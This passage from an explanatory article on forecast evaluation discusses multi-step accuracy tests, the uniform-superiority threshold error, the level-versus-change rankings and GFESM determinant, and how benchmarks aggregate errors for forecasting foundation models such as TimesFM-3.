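However, the persistence forecast, which needs no training, also got worse, from 5.8% to 7.3%, so the two tests must have used forecast origins of different difficulty. Relative to persistence, the year-long N-BEATS model was slightly better on day 30 than the 30-day version, and considerably better on day 90 than the 90-day version. This supports the paper's conclusion that one N-BEATS model can cover all the horizons, although the raw errors seem to contradict it.

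The paper also compares unlike quantities when it discusses this protocol. It compares the error of ETS on day 30 with 3.6%, its average error over a 30-day path. The error on day 30 of those shorter forecasts was 5.8%.

### Better at every step or better on average

If a researcher compares two models separately at each of 24 steps, the worse model will probably look better at some of them by chance, and the researcher can choose which steps to report. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) proposes two ways to judge all the steps together.

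Let $d_{t,h}$ be model A's loss minus model B's loss at step $h$ from origin $t$, where the loss is, for example, the squared error. Let $\mu_h$ be its expected value, so a positive $\mu_h$ means that B is better at that step. Model B has uniform superiority if

$$\min_h \mu_h > 0$$

and average superiority if

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\mu_h > 0$$

for weights $w_h$ that add up to 1. Uniform superiority requires B to be better at every step. Average superiority lets a gain at one step make up for a loss at another, so it depends on the weights.

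Suppose the errors in the four-step example were typical of many forecasts. The mechanistic model's squared error minus the learned model's is −96, −108, 0 and +336 at the four steps, so neither model is better at every step. The average difference is +33 with equal weights, which ranks the learned model higher, but −37 with weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1, which ranks the mechanistic model higher.

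Real forecasts give only estimates of $\mu_h$, so each standard needs a significance test. Both tests build on a statistic that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced for a single step in 1995. With $T$ origins, it is

$$t_h = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d_h}{\hat\sigma_h}$$

where $\bar d_h$ is the average loss difference at step $h$ and $\hat\sigma_h$ measures its variability, allowing for correlation between forecasts from nearby origins. The uniform test uses the smallest of these statistics, and the average test applies the same formula to the weighted loss differences:

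$$t_{\text{uniform}} = \min_h t_h, \qquad t_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\sum_h w_h \bar d_h}{\hat\zeta}$$

Here $\hat\zeta$ measures the variability of the weighted average.

For example, suppose the average loss differences at three steps are 1.2, 1.9 and 1.6, with standard errors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The single-step statistics are 2.4, 1.9 and 0.8, and the uniform statistic is the smallest of these, 0.8. The equally weighted average difference is 1.57. If the loss differences at the three steps are independent, its standard error is 0.76 and the average statistic is 2.05, above the usual one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard error is 1.17 and the statistic is 1.34, below the threshold. Adding steps therefore adds less evidence when the same errors persist from step to step.

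Quaedvlieg applied both tests to 170 monthly US economic series, comparing direct and iterated forecasts from autoregressive models at 2 to 24 months ahead. Single-step tests gave unstable results. With models that used four past values, iterated forecasts were significantly better for almost half the series at 19 months but for only about 30% at 20 months. Iterated forecasts were better for 50 to 70% of the series under the average test, and for about 20% under the uniform test when it covered all steps up to 24 months.

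### Why the uniform test rejected too often

The uniform test needs a threshold for its smallest statistic. Quaedvlieg calculated one by resampling blocks of the data, assuming that the two models were equally good at every step. Under that assumption, the smallest of many statistics will usually be negative, so the threshold falls as the number of steps increases and can become negative.

*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) shows that this assumption makes the test reject too often. Suppose B is as good as A at one step and much better at all the others. B is then not better at every step, so a 5% test should reject in favour of uniform superiority at most 5% of the time. The smallest statistic will almost always come from the tied step, where it is approximately standard normal, so the correct threshold is 1.64 for any number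 of steps.

A simple case shows how large the error can be. If the statistics at different steps are independent, a threshold $c$ chosen under equality at all $H$ steps satisfies

$$P(Z > c)^H = 0.05$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. In the case with one tied step, the test then wrongly declares uniform superiority with probability $0.05^{1/H}$:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
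| Threshold | 1.64 | 0.76 | 0.07 | −0.65 |
| False rejections | 5% | 22% | 47% | 74% |

Real forecast errors are correlated across steps, which makes the distortion smaller. Monschang and colleagues simulated correlated steps and still found that false rejections increased sharply with the number of steps.

Under the corrected rule, B counts as uniformly superior only if it passes an ordinary one-sided test at every step. If the models are tied at several steps, B wrongly passes much less than 5% of the time. A real but small advantage often goes undetected.

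Monschang and colleagues then retested four of the economic series. Quaedvlieg had found that iterated forecasts were uniformly better over every range of steps for a manufacturing and trade ratio and an interest rate. With the correct threshold, these results were significant only for the range that contained a single step, two months ahead. The smallest statistic for an employment series was negative, but Quaedvlieg had reported support for iterated forecasts because the threshold was even lower. The evidence for direct forecasts of a bond yield disappeared with the correct threshold.

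Monschang and colleagues call the earlier uniform results "statistically invalid". The average test does not have this fault, so its evidence for iterated forecasts remains. Direct and iterated forecasts may still differ in accuracy when a uniform test finds no difference, since a strict test can miss a real one. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026) published the final version under the same title, and it still focuses on a uniform test with the correct error rate.

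Monschang and colleagues also suggest a standard that is less strict than uniform superiority but needs no weights. It sorts each model's expected losses from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. In the four-step example, these totals are 4, 40, 184 and 584 for the mechanistic model and 64, 164, 308 and 452 for the learned one. The mechanistic model has the lower total in the first three comparisons and the learned model in the last, so this standard would not rank them either. Sorting also discards information about which step each loss comes from, and that information matters to anyone who needs accuracy at a particular time.

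### Levels and changes

Even with fixed steps and weights, mean squared error can rank models differently when the same forecast path is described in another way. *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* (Clements and Hendry, 1993) points out that one method can be best for the level of a series and another for its changes. A forecast of 102 followed by 126 is also a forecast of a rise of 24, so the two descriptions contain the same information.

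The error in a forecast change is the difference between two successive errors in the level. In the four-step example, this reverses the ranking:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, error in level | +2 | +6 | +12 | +20 | 12.1 |
| Mechanistic, error in change | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | 5.5 |
| Learned, error in level | −10 | +12 | −12 | +8 | 10.6 |
| Learned, error in change | −10 | +22 | −24 | +20 | 19.7 |

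The mechanistic model drifts steadily away from the actual values, so its forecast of the change from one step to the next is only slightly wrong. The learned model's errors alternate in sign, so it forecasts these changes very poorly. A hospital planning how many beds it needs would care about the level, while someone trying to tell whether an epidemic is speeding up would care about the changes.

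Clements and Hendry wanted a measure that gives the same ranking for both. Let the vector $u_i$ contain the errors at all $H$ steps from origin $i$. Their generalised forecast error second moment (GFESM) is the determinant of the average of the products of these errors:

$$\hat\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{GFESM} = \det\hat\Phi$$

The diagonal of $\hat\Phi$ contains the mean squared error at each step, and the other entries show how errors at different steps move together. Converting levels to changes multiplies each error vector by a matrix $M$ with determinant 1. The measure then becomes

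$$\det(M\hat\Phi M^{\top}) = (\det M)^2\det\hat\Phi = \det\hat\Phi$$

so it stays the same.

For two steps with RMSEs $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $r$ between the errors, the determinant is

$$s_1^2 s_2^2(1-r^2)$$

Suppose model A has RMSEs of 1 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the errors at the two steps, while model B has RMSEs of 1 and 1.5 and uncorrelated errors. Their determinants are 0.76 and 2.25, so A scores better although B is at least as accurate at both steps. This is because most of A's error at step 2 is predictable from its error at step 1, and the determinant includes only the unpredictable part. But a user who must act at the forecast origin does not yet know the error at step 1, and will prefer B if they mainly need the level at step 2.

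*Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy* (Martinez, 2017) builds a significance test on this measure. In simulations, the test was worse than existing ones at detecting differences in bias but much better at detecting differences in variances, correlations and how errors develop over time. A constant bias affects every step in the same way, so the determinant partly treats it as one persistent error.

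Martinez also compared Federal Reserve staff forecasts with four models based on economic theory. For interest rates, the staff had a solid advantage at individual steps, but the models added value when the test considered the whole path. For inflation, the staff forecasts were better both at individual steps and over the whole path.

The determinant also needs at least as many forecast origins as steps. With fewer, every model scores zero, the best possible score, however poor its forecasts. Both models in the four-step example would score zero because there is only one origin. The same would happen for each product in the year-long electronics forecasts, which have three origins and 365 steps.

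With somewhat more data, the estimate is usually too low. For independent, normally distributed error vectors with mean zero,

$$E[\det\hat\Phi] = \det\Phi \times \prod_{j=0}^{H-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the true matrix. With four steps and ten origins, the estimate averages half the true value, and with ten steps and 20 origins, only 7%. This factor is the same for every model, so it does not favour one by itself, but estimates based on so few forecasts also vary widely. Successive origins usually overlap, which leaves even less independent information.

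In *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Fildes replied that keeping the same ranking under a linear transformation is only one of several qualities a measure needs. They also argued that Clements and Hendry's simulation had no obvious relation to real data, and that earlier studies had already shown mean squared error, which uses the same squared errors as the determinant, to be a poor basis for comparing methods across series.

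The objection about squared errors is strongest for comparisons across many series. It does not resolve the problem Clements and Hendry raised about levels and changes, which can arise within a single series, as the four-step example shows. The determinant solves that problem but loses the direct link to the size of the errors at each step. When the use of the forecast is known, it is simpler to score the level or the change, whichever matters for that use.

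### How benchmarks combine steps and datasets

Benchmarks for foundation models also have to combine results from many series and datasets. MASE gives each step equal weight within a series. To combine tasks, fev-bench takes the geometric mean of baseline-normalised errors. The M4 competition, whose data many researchers still use, averages two ratios instead:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{baseline}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

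On 1,000 monthly M4 series, *Foundation or Formula?* reports a symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) of 8.05% and a MASE of 0.929 for TimesFM-3. Relative to the baseline's 9.22% and 1.092, these give an overall score of 0.862. The previous version, TimesFM-2.5, had a higher sMAPE but a lower MASE, so the ranking of the two versions depends on the measure. The overall score puts TimesFM-3 ahead by only 0.002.

The type of average can affect rankings just as much. If the four lengths of the drifting seasonal series count as four datasets, the arithmetic mean of MASE is 3% lower for TimesFM-3 than for automatic ARIMA. But the geometric mean is 5% lower for automatic ARIMA, because this average gives less weight to ARIMA's single large failure.

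An arithmetic mean can also give too much weight to datasets that are hard for every model. TimesFM-3 has a mean MASE of 1.44 over the nine simulated processes, and the process with a trend contributes a third of that. Rankings avoid this problem but don't reflect the size of the differences. On the M4 series, TiRex, a small foundation model, had a better combined score than a combination of classical methods but a worse average rank.

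The paper on TimesFM-3 emphasises the worst case: the highest ratio of a method's error to that of the best method in the same test. TimesFM-3 looks especially good on this measure for the first 12 steps, but not for long forecasts. These figures come from a longer simulation and exclude a process whose growth levels off:

| Worst ratio to the best method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
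|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |

When the past data in the excluded process had already levelled off, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall from about 200 to 128 by step 48, but the actual series stayed near 200. A benchmark that stopped at 12 steps would not have shown this failure.

A method's worst-case ratio also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In another version of the simulation, the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the seasonal period. Automatic ARIMA's error in its worst test stayed the same, but its ratio to the best method's error fell because the seasonal naïve forecast was less accurate there without the given period. The worst ratios for automatic ARIMA and TimesFM-3 became almost equal, at 1.58 and 1.55.

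Critics also question whether public benchmarks test the models on new data. *Foundation or Formula?* cites an analysis by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. Others object that benchmarks often use poorly tuned classical baselines and leave out the combinations that win forecasting competitions. Changing how errors are averaged cannot correct for overlap with training data or for weak or missing baselines.

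Testing a model on data from after its training avoids most of the risk that it memorised the answers. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, automatic ARIMA had a mean MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, which is 12% higher. The medians differed by only 4%, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's mean, including forecasts that extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what happened.
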